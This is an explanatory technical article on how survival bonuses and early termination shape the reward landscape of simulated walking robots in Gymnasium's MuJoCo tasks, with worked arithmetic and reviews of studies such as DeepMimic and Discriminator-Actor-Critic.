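# Survival Bonuses, Early Termination and Local Optima in Simulated Locomotion

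## The walking tasks and how they pay the learner

Simulated locomotion is a family of test problems in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. A physics engine simulates a jointed body, such as a one-legged hopper or a humanoid. The program sets the torque at each joint many times a second, and the reward increases with the body's forward speed.

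Most of these tasks also share two rules. The robot receives a fixed reward, the survival bonus, for every step on which it has not fallen. When it falls, the episode ends and it receives no further reward, which researchers call early termination. These rules are meant to encourage balance as well as speed, but they also change which behaviours score well. Some learners settle on standing still until time runs out, and others on lunging forward and falling, although the designers wanted the robot to walk. This gap between the written reward and the intended behaviour is an example of reward misspecification. The walking tasks are convenient for studying it because the whole reward fits on one line and anyone who watches a video can tell whether the robot walks.

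### The robots

Much of the published work uses one set of tasks, which first appeared in 2016 in OpenAI's library Gym. The Farama Foundation, a nonprofit that houses open-source reinforcement learning projects, now maintains the successor library, Gymnasium. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski, Terry and colleagues, 2024) describes the library as a maintained common interface between learning programs and a wide range of built-in tasks. MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), an engine that DeepMind acquired in 2021 and open-sourced in 2022, simulates the physics. Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* lists eleven tasks that run on it. Six are relevant here, and the figures below come from their reference pages: Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, *Walker2D*, *Ant*, *Humanoid*, *Half Cheetah* and *Swimmer*.

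Hopper is a flat figure that moves only within a vertical plane. It has a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot, joined by three hinges. Walker2d adds a second leg to the same design, for a total of seven body parts and six hinges. Ant is a three-dimensional body, 75 cm tall, with four legs and eight hinges. Humanoid has a torso, two legs and two arms, and the learner controls 17 torques.

HalfCheetah and Swimmer, by contrast, have no failure condition. HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional runner with a front leg and a back leg, and Swimmer is a chain of three links in a viscous fluid. If a HalfCheetah lands on its back, the episode continues until time runs out, whether the runner lies still or keeps wriggling.

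Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, which announced the current version, dates the robot models to about 2012 and calls them unrealistic compared with actual robots. It adds that the best training algorithms can solve even the most complex of the tasks. The tasks are valuable now because hundreds of papers, if not thousands, have used them to test many different methods on the same few reward formulas.

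### States, policies and returns

At each step the learner receives the body's state, which consists of the positions and angles of its parts and how fast they are changing. The state has 11 numbers in Hopper and 348 in Humanoid, and by default it leaves out how far the robot has travelled. The learner then outputs an action, one torque per motor, and the simulator advances time by a fraction of a second and returns a reward and the next state. The policy is the function that maps states to actions. It is usually a neural network, but a plain matrix of weights can also work.

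An episode is one run of the task, from a starting pose until the run ends. All four walkers start upright, with small random differences between episodes, and by default an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. The duration of a step depends on the task, so 1,000 steps take 8 seconds of simulated time in Hopper and Walker2d, 15 in Humanoid and 50 in Ant.

The sum of the rewards in an episode is its return. Many learning methods work with a discounted return instead, in which a reward t steps ahead counts only γᵗ times its face value:

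G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A common choice is 0.99, which is also the default for MushroomRL's Hopper environment, along with a 1,000-step horizon (*Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.hopper*). At that value, a reward 100 steps ahead is weighted at about 37% of an immediate one, and a reward at the end of a full episode at almost zero. Papers normally report undiscounted scores, so the quantity a method improves in training often differs from the one in its results table.

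### The reward formula

For all six tasks the reward at each step has the form

r = f + b − c

where f is the forward reward, b the survival bonus and c a cost. The forward reward is the body's speed in the right direction, in metres per second, times a weight; it turns negative if the robot moves backwards. The bonus is a constant. The cost is mainly a control cost, a weight times the sum of the squared torques, which discourages violent movement. Ant and Humanoid also pay a small contact cost for hard impacts. The current defaults are as follows.

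| Task | Bonus b | Forward weight | Control-cost weight | Contact-cost weight | What ends the episode before the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | none | torso height of 0.7 m or less; torso tilt of 0.2 rad or more either way; another state value at or beyond ±100 |
| Walker2d | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | none | torso height not between 0.8 and 2.0 m; torso tilt of 1 rad or more either way |
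| Ant | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | torso height outside 0.2 to 1.0 m; a state value that is no longer finite |
| Humanoid | 5 | 1.25 | 0.1 | 0.0000005 | torso height outside 1.0 to 2.0 m |
| HalfCheetah | none | 1 | 0.1 | none | nothing |
| Swimmer | none | 1 | 0.0001 | none | nothing |

In the library, a robot inside its allowed range is "healthy", and the bonus is the "healthy reward". "Fall" is a loose word for leaving that range. A Hopper that leans by about 11.5 degrees has "fallen" even if its foot is still on the ground, whereas a Walker2d may lean by up to 57 degrees. Ant and Humanoid have no tilt limit. An Ant on its back is healthy as long as its torso stays above 0.2 m, but an Ant that jumps above 1 m ends the episode. Humanoid starts at a height of 1.4 m and can crouch deeply without penalty.

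Now take a Humanoid that stands still for a whole episode. Its forward reward is zero and its bonus is 5, so over 1,000 steps it collects

1,000 × 5 = 5,000 points,

less its costs. Those costs are small. Each of the 17 torques can reach at most 0.4, so the control cost cannot exceed 0.1 × 17 × 0.4² = 0.272 per step, or 272 over the episode. Even a Humanoid that strained every motor to its limit while it stood there would keep more than 4,700 points before the contact cost, which has a weight of five ten-millionths. If it walked at a steady 1 metre per second instead, the forward reward would add 1,250. Standing still therefore earns about four fifths of what a slow but complete walk earns.

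The same sum gives 1,000 points for a motionless Hopper, Walker2d or Ant, and zero for a HalfCheetah or a Swimmer. The library sets its reward threshold, which marks good performance, at 3,800 for Hopper and 6,000 for Ant. Unlike the other walkers, Ant has a control cost large enough to matter. With all eight motors at full torque, it comes to 0.5 × 8 = 4 points a step, four times the bonus. So an Ant that thrashes about can lose points on every step it survives, which a Hopper can do only by moving backwards.

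### Falls and time limits

An episode can end because the robot has fallen or because it has reached the limit of 1,000 steps, and a learning algorithm should handle the two cases differently. A fall rules out any further reward, but a robot stopped by the time limit may still be upright and would have kept receiving reward if the simulation had continued.

For years, Gym returned a single "done" flag at each step, which did not show whether the task had ended or time had run out, as Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* notes. Since version 0.26, each step has returned two flags, "terminated" for when the task's own rules end the episode and "truncated" for when something outside the task does. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains the change at length.

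The distinction between termination and reaching a time limit matters most to methods that train a critic, a learned estimate of future return. The critic's training target for a step is the reward plus γ times the critic's own estimate for the next state, a practice known as bootstrapping. According to the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, code should drop the second term when the episode has terminated and keep it when the episode has only reached its time limit. For example, with γ at 0.99 and ignoring penalties, a Humanoid that stands forever at 5 points per step has a discounted return of 5 / (1 − 0.99) = 500. The correct target on the last step before the limit is therefore 5 + 0.99 × 500 = 500. Code that mistakes the time limit for a fall sets the target at 5, which trains the critic to value a healthy upright robot as if it were about to fall.

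### The correction in version 5

Earlier versions of Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid gave the survival bonus on every step, even when the robot was already unhealthy. Version 5, released with Gymnasium 1.0.0 in October 2024, gives it only when the robot is healthy, and the reference pages of all four tasks list this fix. HalfCheetah and Swimmer have no survival bonus, so they needed no fix.

Under the default settings, the old rule gave only one extra bonus per fall, because the episode ends on the first unhealthy step. A Humanoid that fell on its twentieth step used to receive 20 × 5 = 100 points in bonuses and now receives 95, while one that stands to the end receives 5,000 under either rule. Since every fall loses the same amount, the fix preserves the undiscounted ranking of early and late falls but widens the gap between robots that fall and robots that do not. It also makes the fall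 affect the reward on the step where it happens. Previously, that step earned the usual bonus, and the learner could detect the failure only from the end of the episode.

The Farama Foundation reports that the correction made learning faster. The claim is plausible, but comparing old and new scores can't confirm it, because version 5 also made other changes. It restored Humanoid's contact cost, which a bug had held at zero in version 4, and it gave Walker2d's feet equal friction; the right foot previously had less than half the friction of the left. The foundation warns that training results differ between versions 4 and 5, except in a few tasks such as HalfCheetah. Nearly all experiments from before October 2024 used the older rule, but both rules give the learner the same reward for standing still.

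### Two other sets of tasks

PyBullet is another physics engine with its own versions of these robots, and work on evolution strategies has often used it. Its reward has the same outline, with a more detailed bill for effort. There are six components:

- a survival bonus, which turns into a penalty on the step where the robot falls
- progress, the speed at which the robot approaches a distant target
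- an electricity cost, which grows with torque times joint speed
- a stall cost on the squared torque, which a motor incurs even when it pushes without turning
- a cost for each joint that sits at the end of its range
- a cost for feet that collide with something other than the floor.

Only progress rewards travel. A robot that stands quietly collects the bonus and avoids most of the costs, much as in Gymnasium.

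Tasks with the same name, such as "Hopper", can pose quite different problems in Gymnasium and the DeepMind Control Suite, which also runs on MuJoCo. In the Control Suite, walking episodes run for their full length even if the robot falls. Each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, and the reward for walking is scaled by how upright the robot is, whereas Gymnasium adds a separate constant. A robot that falls in the first second spends the rest of the episode on the floor unless it learns to get up, after which it can earn reward again.

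### Three families of learners

Parameter-space search looks for better values for the policy's weights. It makes slightly altered copies of the policy, runs each for one or more whole episodes, and compares their returns. Evolution strategies, random search and CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) all work this way. Events within an episode matter only through their effect on the total reward. If we ignore the control cost, a Hopper that stands for 1,000 steps and one that runs at 3 metres per second and falls after 250 steps both return 1,000 points, so these methods rate them equally.

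Policy-gradient methods keep the weights fixed while the robot is moving and add noise to its actions. Afterwards they raise the probability of the actions that turned out better than expected and lower that of the rest. The best-known examples are TRPO (trust region policy optimization) and PPO (proximal policy optimization). Because these methods evaluate each action separately, a good stride can earn credit even in an episode that ends badly. They usually discount future rewards, and they discard their data after each round of updates, so they keep needing new episodes.

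Replay-based methods store each transition, meaning the state, the action, the reward, the next state and whether the episode terminated there, and repeatedly train a critic on random samples from this store. The policy then shifts towards the actions that the critic rates highest. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), its successor TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) and SAC (soft actor-critic) belong to this family, and the Farama Foundation names TD3 and SAC as the algorithms that can solve even the hardest MuJoCo tasks. Reusing transitions reduces the amount of simulated experience these methods need, but also makes them depend heavily on the critic. The critic learns about a fall mainly through the termination flag, which removes all future reward from the training target for that transition.

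## What ending an episode early does to the objective

When a fall ends the episode, the usual formal treatment sends the robot to an absorbing state, which it can never leave and where every step has zero reward. The simulator skips those steps, but they still affect the objective because their zeros replace the rewards the robot would have received by staying up. A fall therefore lowers the robot's total reward if it would have kept gaining points, and raises it if it would have kept losing them.

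A robot that loses 0.5 points on every step, because the penalty for using its motors exceeds its reward for progress, loses 500 points over a full episode of 1,000 steps. If it falls on step 20, ending the episode, it loses only 10. A method that maximises return will therefore teach this robot to fall as early as possible. Discounting narrows the gap but doesn't reverse it. With γ at 0.99, the robot loses 50 points over the full episode and about 9 if it falls on step 20. The gap comes entirely from the termination rule. If the episode continued after the fall, as it does in HalfCheetah, the robot would keep losing 0.5 points per step on the floor.

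Gymnasium's Ant comes close to this example under its default settings. If an untrained policy picks each of the eight torques uniformly at random, from full power in one direction to full power in the other, its control cost averages 0.5 × 8 × 1/3 = 1.33 points a step. The survival bonus adds 1 point, so the Ant loses about a third of a point per step until it learns to move more gently or happens to end the episode.

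Whether ending an episode early gives a higher total depends on all the reward still to come, not just the next few steps. A robot that loses 0.5 points a step for 100 steps and then earns 2 points a step for the other 900 finishes 1,750 points ahead, so its best policy is to continue through the bad start. But an untrained learner has only experienced the losses, and among the episodes it has seen, the short ones scored best. *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025), which trains a two-legged robot to imitate reference motions, justifies its survival reward on the grounds that, without one, the character may seek early termination at the beginning of training.

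*HuMBLE* (2026), a method for training walking robots on human motion, also gives a constant reward at each step to discourage early endings, and says that this keeps the total reward positive. That is true only if the constant exceeds the largest penalty the robot can incur. Humanoid's bonus exceeds its control cost even at full torque, but Ant's does not.

### The bonus as a penalty for falling

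Suppose that a robot collects a bonus b on each of T steps and then falls. The discounted value of its bonuses is a geometric series:

b + γb + γ²b + … + γᵀ⁻¹b = b(1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

which we can split into two parts:

b/(1 − γ) − γᵀ × b/(1 − γ)

The term before the minus sign is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The second term is a penalty of b/(1 − γ) for falling, multiplied by γᵀ because the fall happens T steps in the future. With b = 5 and γ = 0.99, the penalty is 500, so giving 5 points for every upright step is the same objective, apart from a constant, as subtracting 500 points for a fall.

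As a check, a Humanoid that falls after 20 steps collects discounted bonuses of about 91 points. Subtracting the discounted penalty for the fall from 500 gives the same total, 500 − 0.818 × 500 ≈ 91. Walking forever at 1 metre per second earns a discounted forward reward of 1.25 / 0.01 = 125 points, so the 500-point penalty for one fall is four times that.

The penalty for falling depends on the discount factor as much as on the bonus. The same bonus of 5 points per step gives a penalty of 50 at γ = 0.9 and 5,000 at γ = 0.999. Raising γ to give future rewards more weight can also make the penalty ten or a hundred times as large, even though the reward function stays the same.

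Without discounting, the sum is simpler. A robot that falls after T of H steps collects

bT = bH − b(H − T)

so it pays b for every step it has lost. For a Humanoid, a fall after 20 steps costs 4,900 points and a fall after 990 steps costs 50. Under discounting, the fine at the moment of the fall is 500 whenever it happens, provided that the learner treats the time limit as an interruption and not as an end.

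Both versions of the formula also show that the bonus changes behaviour only when combined with a termination rule. If someone added 5 points per step to HalfCheetah, where nothing ends the episode early, every policy would gain 5,000 points and their ranking would stay the same.

*Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026) trains a simulated rat to match target speeds, in episodes of 100 steps that end early if the trunk or upper limbs touch the ground or the body tips by more than 45 degrees. Each step before termination earns an alive reward of 1 with a weight of 0.2. According to the paper, this discourages early termination "without shaping behavior". Whether that is true depends partly on what counts as shaping, but the phrase can mislead. The alive reward adds the same 20 points to every policy that never falls, so it doesn't affect how those policies compare, but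 it does affect the comparison when one policy falls more than another.

Ignoring control costs and discounting, a Hopper that moves at 1 metre per second for the full 1,000 steps earns 1,000 points of forward reward. One that runs at 3 metres per second but falls after 400 steps earns 1,200, so it scores higher. The default bonus of 1 point per step raises the totals to 2,000 and 1,600, which puts the slower Hopper ahead even though the bonus for each step is the same whatever the gait.

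### Why the bonus is not neutral

Researchers have a precise test for additions to a reward that leave the best policy unchanged. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved a theorem about reward shaping, which means adding reward terms that are meant to guide learning and are not the goal itself. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, its potential, to each state. On every move from a state s to a state s′, add

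F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward. The theorem guarantees that a policy that was best before the addition is still best after it. The converse also holds, in a qualified sense: for any addition that does not have this form, there is some task in which it changes the best policy.

The potential works somewhat like height. Moving to a state with a higher potential adds reward, and moving back takes the same amount away, so a robot cannot gain by going in circles. Grześ (2017) notes in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that earlier forms of shaping did allow this. When they gave a positive reward in one area and no penalty for leaving it, learners gained more by returning to it repeatedly.

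Episodes that end need an extra condition, which Grześ derives by adding up the shaping rewards over a whole episode. In the sum, the potential of every intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. For an episode of N moves, what is left is

γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(starting state)

No action can affect the starting state, so its term is harmless. The final state does depend on what the robot did, so its term can favour one ending over another. Grześ gives an example with two endings, worth 0 and 100 points. If their potentials are 1,000 and 10, the shaped rewards become 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, and the 0-point ending earns more whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends fixes this.

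Now we can try to write the survival bonus in this form. Give every upright state the potential −b/(1 − γ). A step from one upright state to another then pays

γ × (−b/(1 − γ)) + b/(1 − γ) = b

which is exactly the bonus. But the fallen state ends the episode, so its potential has to be zero, and the step on which the robot falls would have to pay

γ × 0 + b/(1 − γ) = b/(1 − γ)

For a Humanoid, that is a reward of 500 points for falling over. The current version of the task gives no reward on that step, which is equivalent to the penalty in the previous derivation.

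Without discounting, restoring the lost bonuses would add b for every lost step, or 600 points for the Hopper that falls after 400 steps. Its total would rise from 1,600 to 2,200, against 2,000 for the slow Hopper, which would restore its original lead of 200 points. No designer would want this, because it would cancel the whole effect of the survival bonus, which people add so that robots that fall score worse than their forward reward alone would suggest. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which tests reward functions written by language models, warns more generally that in tasks that can terminate, a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending.

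The bonus can leave the best policy unchanged even when the theorem's condition is broken. If the best policy without a bonus never falls, it loses no bonus by ending an episode early, so it is still the best once the bonus is added. This is probably true of most of the standard walking tasks, where a good runner can last the full 1,000 steps. But the bonus does change the ranking of the worse policies, which a learner has to pass through on its way to the best one. A policy that stands still moves above many that move and fall, though all of them are far from the best.

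### A pendulum with one adjustable number

The order of the worse policies determines the shape of the landscape that a learner has to cross: the return, plotted against the policy's weights. Ordinary policies have too many weights for anyone to draw that landscape in full. Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, therefore studied a pendulum that has to balance upright under a policy with a single parameter θ:

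torque = θ × α

Here α is the pendulum's angle from the vertical, in radians. The score for each value of θ is its average cost over ten episodes, each from a different starting angle, and lower is better. An episode's cost is the undiscounted sum of α² + w × torque² over its steps, where w is normally 1.

In an episode of 200 steps without early termination, the landscape has two low points. The global optimum lies at about θ = −0.1. In the study's equations, gravity contributes 0.0981 × sin α, so a θ of −0.1 just cancels it near the upright position. The other low point lies near θ = 0, where the policy applies almost no torque and the pendulum hangs down. The angle penalty is at its maximum there, but there is almost no effort penalty, and a slightly stronger torque would increase the effort penalty without holding the pendulum up. Hämäläinen and colleagues compare this false optimum to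 a simulated humanoid that rests on the ground, which they say is easy to produce by penalizing effort too heavily.

In their plots, a higher effort weight w makes the two low points closer to equal relative to their surroundings, so a search that samples widely is more likely to end up at the wrong one. Longer episodes also make the false optimum more pronounced, because the pendulum has more time to drift from upright and accumulate cost.

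They then ended the episode whenever the angle exceeded 2.0 radians (about 115 degrees) in either direction, which is well below the horizontal. The false optimum at θ = 0 disappeared because the pendulum could no longer reach the hanging position and settle there.

Termination removed one false optimum, but because every step still carried a cost, it created another at θ = 0.5. When θ is positive, the policy pushes the pendulum in the direction it is already leaning. The pendulum soon passes the limit, which ends the episode and stops the costs. The same problem occurs with the robot that loses 0.5 points a step, but this system is simple enough to plot completely.

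Hämäläinen and colleagues found that the new false optimum went away when they added an alive bonus to each step before termination. They also suggest applying a penalty on the last step. The derivation above shows that, with discounting, a bonus and a suitably large penalty are interchangeable. Without discounting, as in the pendulum study, they differ because a fixed penalty must outweigh all the negative reward that an early ending avoids. For the robot that loses 0.5 points a step, only a penalty above 490 would deter a fall on step 20, whereas any bonus above 0.5 makes continuing worthwhile throughout the episode.

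Another way out is to replace the costs with rewards that cannot be negative. In the study, the reward per step is

e^(−α²) + w × e^(−torque²)

which is largest when the pendulum is upright and at rest, and never falls below zero. Termination then removes false optima without needing a bonus, and nobody has to tune the size of one. Hämäläinen and colleagues suggest this combination as a default, but it has a price. When they used CMA-ES to search directly for a sequence of torques, the version with rewards converged more slowly than the version with costs. In the same experiments, termination itself made little difference to how well the search performed. The pendulum is better evidence of where the false optima lie than of how often a real search gets caught in them.

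To test whether the same pattern holds for a larger body, they used a three-dimensional humanoid from Unity's Machine Learning Agents framework. It has 16 joints, and its episode ends when any part other than the feet touches the ground. They trained a neural network policy with PPO in episodes of 1 to 10 seconds. Because the network had more than two million weights, they plotted only a slice of the landscape, measuring the return across a plane through the trained policy defined by two random directions. With termination, the local optima in these slices disappeared. They also disappeared when the search was for sequences of joint targets instead of a policy.

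The humanoid result supports only part of the pendulum result. It shows termination removing local optima but does not test whether negative rewards create new ones. The humanoid slices are also weaker evidence than the pendulum's full curve, because a random slice through many dimensions tends to miss local optima, as Hämäläinen and colleagues show with test functions. A smooth slice therefore does not prove that the rest of the landscape is smooth, although a bump in a slice does show that the landscape is uneven there.

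### What early termination does to the training data

Termination also changes what the learner practises. In *DeepMimic*, Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) used PPO to train simulated characters to reproduce recorded movements, from walking to backflips. The reward measures how closely the character's pose and motion match the recording. An episode ends when certain parts, such as the torso or head, touch the ground, and the character receives zero reward for the remaining time. Each reward term is an exponential of a negative error, so the reward is always positive, and a character that falls loses reward even though there is no survival bonus.

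Peng and colleagues give two arguments for this rule. The first is that losing all later reward discourages falling. The second is that without termination, most early training data would show the character struggling on the ground, because a character that has fallen during a flip or a walk will rarely get back to the recorded motion. The network would then use much of its capacity to model situations that don't matter. The researchers compare this to training a classifier on examples drawn overwhelmingly from one category.

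In their setup, the policy acts 30 times a second and a full episode lasts 20 seconds, or 600 steps. If an untrained character falls after one second and the episode continues, 570 of the 600 steps of data come from a body on the floor. If the episode ends at the fall, all of the data comes from before it, and the time saved goes into new attempts.

To measure the effect, they trained policies with and without early termination. In both conditions, training episodes began at random points in the recorded movement. They then tested every policy with termination switched off, so that neither group benefited from the rule during the test. The scores are average returns on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the maximum possible return:

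| Skill | With early termination | Without early termination |
|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.379 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.355 |
| Spinkick | 0.848 | 0.358 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.974 |

For the acrobatic skills, removing termination cut the score by more than half. Peng and colleagues describe the local optimum behind these low scores, in which the character falls and then mimes the movement while lying on the ground. A character on its back can still earn part of the reward by matching the recorded joint angles. The hanging pendulum similarly gets stuck in a poor position where further effort brings no immediate gain.

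Walking hardly changed. The comparison therefore strongly supports early termination for flips and kicks but offers almost no support for it in walking, at least when the learner has a recorded walk to copy and often starts episodes mid-stride. Gymnasium walkers have neither advantage, so we cannot infer from this result how much they depend on early termination.

Most of the scores come from one training run each, although Peng and colleagues report consistent behaviour across several runs. The gaps in the three acrobatic skills are probably too large to be due to chance. But the score is only a loose measure of skill. In another condition, which kept early termination but always started from the same pose, the backflip policy scored 0.730 even though it never learned to flip in the air and only made a small hop backwards.

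The experiment also doesn't show how much each of the two effects contributes. Switching off termination both restores reward after a fall and fills the data with fallen bodies. One could separate the effects by letting the simulation continue after a fall but giving zero reward from then on, which would keep the same objective as termination without filtering the data. If most of the benefit came from the filtering, a designer could look for other ways to skip useless experience without changing the reward.

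Other work uses termination mainly for its effect on the objective. For example, *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) trains a four-legged robot by cutting its future reward when it breaks a constraint. The method relies on that future reward being positive.

### The same sign problem in learned rewards

In adversarial imitation learning, the learner receives recordings of an expert but no reward function. A second neural network, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's moves from the learner's. Its output D lies between 0 and 1 and is high when a state-action pair looks like the expert's. A formula that increases with D gives the learner's reward, and the choice of formula can fix the reward's sign before any training.

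*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) examines three formulas for turning the discriminator's output, D, into a reward. With −log(1 − D), the reward is never negative, so it contains a hidden survival bonus whatever the discriminator has learned. With log D, the reward is never positive, so each step carries a penalty and the learner gains by ending the episode early. AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning) uses the difference, log D − log(1 − D), which can take either sign. Early in training, however, the discriminator easily recognises the learner's clumsy moves, so D is low and the reward is mostly negative. The paper reports that agents then commonly end episodes early to avoid further penalties instead of learning to imitate the expert.

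All of these formulas assume that the absorbing state after the end of the episode has a reward of exactly zero. A designer who writes the reward by hand can weigh that zero against the other terms. A learned reward, however, has no natural zero point, so assigning zero to the end of the episode can make termination look attractive or terrible for reasons unrelated to the expert.

The positive formula causes trouble when the expert finishes quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues show this with a task of three states, in which the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A rival policy goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again, and only then to the goal. They give the discriminator its optimal values for this case, which yield rewards of about 0.3 for the move from state 1 to state 2 and 0.477 for the move to the goal (in base-10 logarithms). The move backwards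 earns about zero, because the expert never makes it. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route is worth

0.3 + 0.99 × 0.477 ≈ 0.77

and the detour is worth

0.3 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.3 + 0.97 × 0.477 ≈ 1.06

The detour yields more total reward than going directly to the goal, although the reward is supposed to encourage imitation. The agent receives reward again each time it revisits a familiar state, and stops receiving it when it reaches the goal.

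The same bias helps in walking tasks. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every state and action in Hopper. The positive formula then gives the same reward on each step, which is a survival bonus with no information about the expert. The learner still reached a return of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's, and did better than behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the expert's actions directly. A Hopper that stands still for the full episode also collects 1,000 points under the ordinary reward, so the score suggests that the learner learned little beyond staying upright, though a slow or short-lived hop could produce the same total.

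This result weakens some of the evidence for imitation methods. If a method uses the positive formula, part of its score on Hopper may come from the hidden bonus, and we can't tell how much from the score alone. Kostrikov and colleagues also point out that it is hard to credit the learned reward for a method's performance when any strictly positive reward produces a good part of it.

Their remedy is to stop assuming that the absorbing state pays zero and to learn its reward instead. They add an extra number to the state, which is 1 after the episode has ended and 0 before, and include the absorbing state in both the expert's and the learner's data. The discriminator can then learn whether the expert tends to end up there. If an absorbing step has a learned reward r, the ending as a whole contributes

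γr / (1 − γ)

to the value of the last action. For r = −5 and γ = 0.99, that is −495, which matches a fine of 500 points one step later. A learned reward of −5 after a fall therefore has the same effect as a survival bonus of 5 before it, and in a task where the expert finishes early, the learned value can be positive instead. Adding this closed-form value directly made training much less stable, so they let the critic learn it from stored transitions.

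The tests used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. With the positive reward formula and no special handling of the absorbing state, the learner failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations. The full method, which learns a reward for the absorbing state, quickly learned to imitate the demonstrators.

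## How the size of the bonus creates two traps: falling forward and standing still

The larger the survival bonus, the more standing still outscores moving and falling. If the bonus is large, a robot that has learned to balance loses points when it first tries to walk and falls. With no bonus, a robot can score well by throwing itself forward and falling.

### The break-even forward reward

Take an episode with a time limit of H steps, and ignore costs and discounting. A robot that stands still until the end collects Hb. A robot that moves with an average forward reward of f, and falls after T steps, collects T(b + f). The moving robot scores higher if

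T(b + f) > Hb

or, rearranged, if f exceeds the break-even value

f* = b(H/T − 1)

If an episode is limited to 1,000 steps and a gait falls after 200, H/T − 1 is 4. The break-even forward reward is therefore 4 points per step with a bonus of 1, and 20 with a bonus of 5. With no bonus, it is zero, so any forward movement beats standing.

Hopper would have to move at 4 metres per second to earn 4 points per step from forward motion. Humanoid has a forward weight of 1.25, so it would have to move at 16 metres per second to earn 20 points per step. For Humanoid, 200 steps last three seconds, so it would have to cover 48 metres before falling to match the reward for standing still.

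The requirement drops quickly as the gait becomes more stable:

| Gait falls after | f* with b = 1 | f* with b = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 19 | 95 |
| 200 steps | 4 | 20 |
| 500 steps | 1 | 5 |
| 800 steps | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 950 steps | 0.05 | 0.26 |

At a fixed speed, a gait earns more reward than standing still if it lasts for more than a fraction b/(b + f) of the episode. At 1 metre per second, that fraction is one half for Hopper and four fifths for Humanoid.

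Early gaits don't last nearly that long, and the usual course of training makes the problem worse. Suppose an untrained Humanoid lurches forward at 1 metre per second and falls on step 20. Staying up for one more step would add 6.25 points, while moving 0.1 metres per second faster would add only 2.5. The learner is therefore likely to work on staying up, and may well learn to stand before it learns to walk. Once it can stand for all 1,000 steps, it can't earn any more of the survival bonus. If it then tries walking at 1 metre per second and falls after 200 steps, its return drops from 5,000 to 1,250. To reach a good walk, it has to pass through or jump over many gaits that score worse than standing.

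A Humanoid that shuffles at 0.05 metres per second and never falls earns about 60 points more than one that stands still. If policies close to the standing one can shuffle without falling, a learner may be able to escape the trap through a series of small gains. But 60 points is little more than 1% of the return, and we can't tell from the formula whether such policies exist.

The time limit matters as much as the bonus. In *A K-fold Method for Baseline Estimation in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Kota, Mishra and colleagues (2017) trained a Hopper with a bonus of 1 in episodes of 500 steps. With that limit, a gait that falls after 200 steps breaks even with standing still at 1.5 points per step instead of 4. Discounting also lowers the break-even point, because it gives little weight to the bonuses a standing robot collects late in the episode.

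### Diving forward when there is no bonus

Without a bonus, the return is Tf, which is proportional to the distance the robot covers before the episode ends. In a hypothetical example, one policy dives forward and earns 4 points per step for 30 steps before it hits the ground. Another shuffles along at 0.05 points per step and never falls.

| Policy | Return with b = 0 | Return with b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
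| Dive: 30 steps at f = 4 | 120 | 150 |
| Shuffle: 1,000 steps at f = 0.05 | 50 | 1,050 |

In Hopper, where a step lasts 8 milliseconds, the dive would cover about 0.96 metres in a quarter of a second, while the shuffle would cover 0.4 metres in eight seconds. The dive goes further, so a reward for distance correctly ranks it above the shuffle. But the shuffle has far more room to improve, because it can speed up, whereas a falling body covers little more than its own length.

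The order reverses once the bonus exceeds about 0.07, the value of b at which 30(4 + b) equals 1,000(0.05 + b). Hopper's default bonus is about 14 times that.

Diving can be a local optimum because caution immediately slows the robot. If it leans less, or brakes to keep its balance, it shortens its lunge and gains nothing unless it also manages to take another step. Kota and colleagues list diving forward among the local optima that a Hopper has to avoid, even though their reward includes the bonus of 1. Their warning makes sense for a robot that can't yet stand, because with that bonus the dive in the example earns 150 points, while toppling on the spot over the same 30 steps earns 30.

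A similar behaviour appears in *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains simulated bodies to reach a target position. In its basic version, the Humanoid lunges at the target at full speed and collapses on arrival. Deepening the neural network from 4 layers to 32 raised the share of runs that reached the target from under 40% to 100%, but the Humanoid spent negligible time there at every depth, so the deeper networks only became better at lunging. When the objective accounted for time spent at the target, the Humanoid slowed down as it approached and kept its balance. Even under the basic version, the four-legged Ant overshot, turned back, and then spent more than 800 of the 1,000 steps at the target.

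Removing the bonus may not prevent standing still either. If a clumsy first movement is penalised more for effort than it is rewarded for progress, its total reward is negative, and a robot that does nothing scores higher with zero. *Curriculum-Based Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Jumping* (2024) warns that a four-legged robot learning to jump may stand still if its rewards are badly scaled, merely minimising penalties such as those for energy use and joint acceleration.

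### A wrong optimum and one that is hard to reach

A bonus could produce a robot that stands still in two ways. It could make standing the best policy, in which case even a perfect learner would stand. Or it could leave walking as the best policy but make it hard to find. A better search can solve only the second problem.

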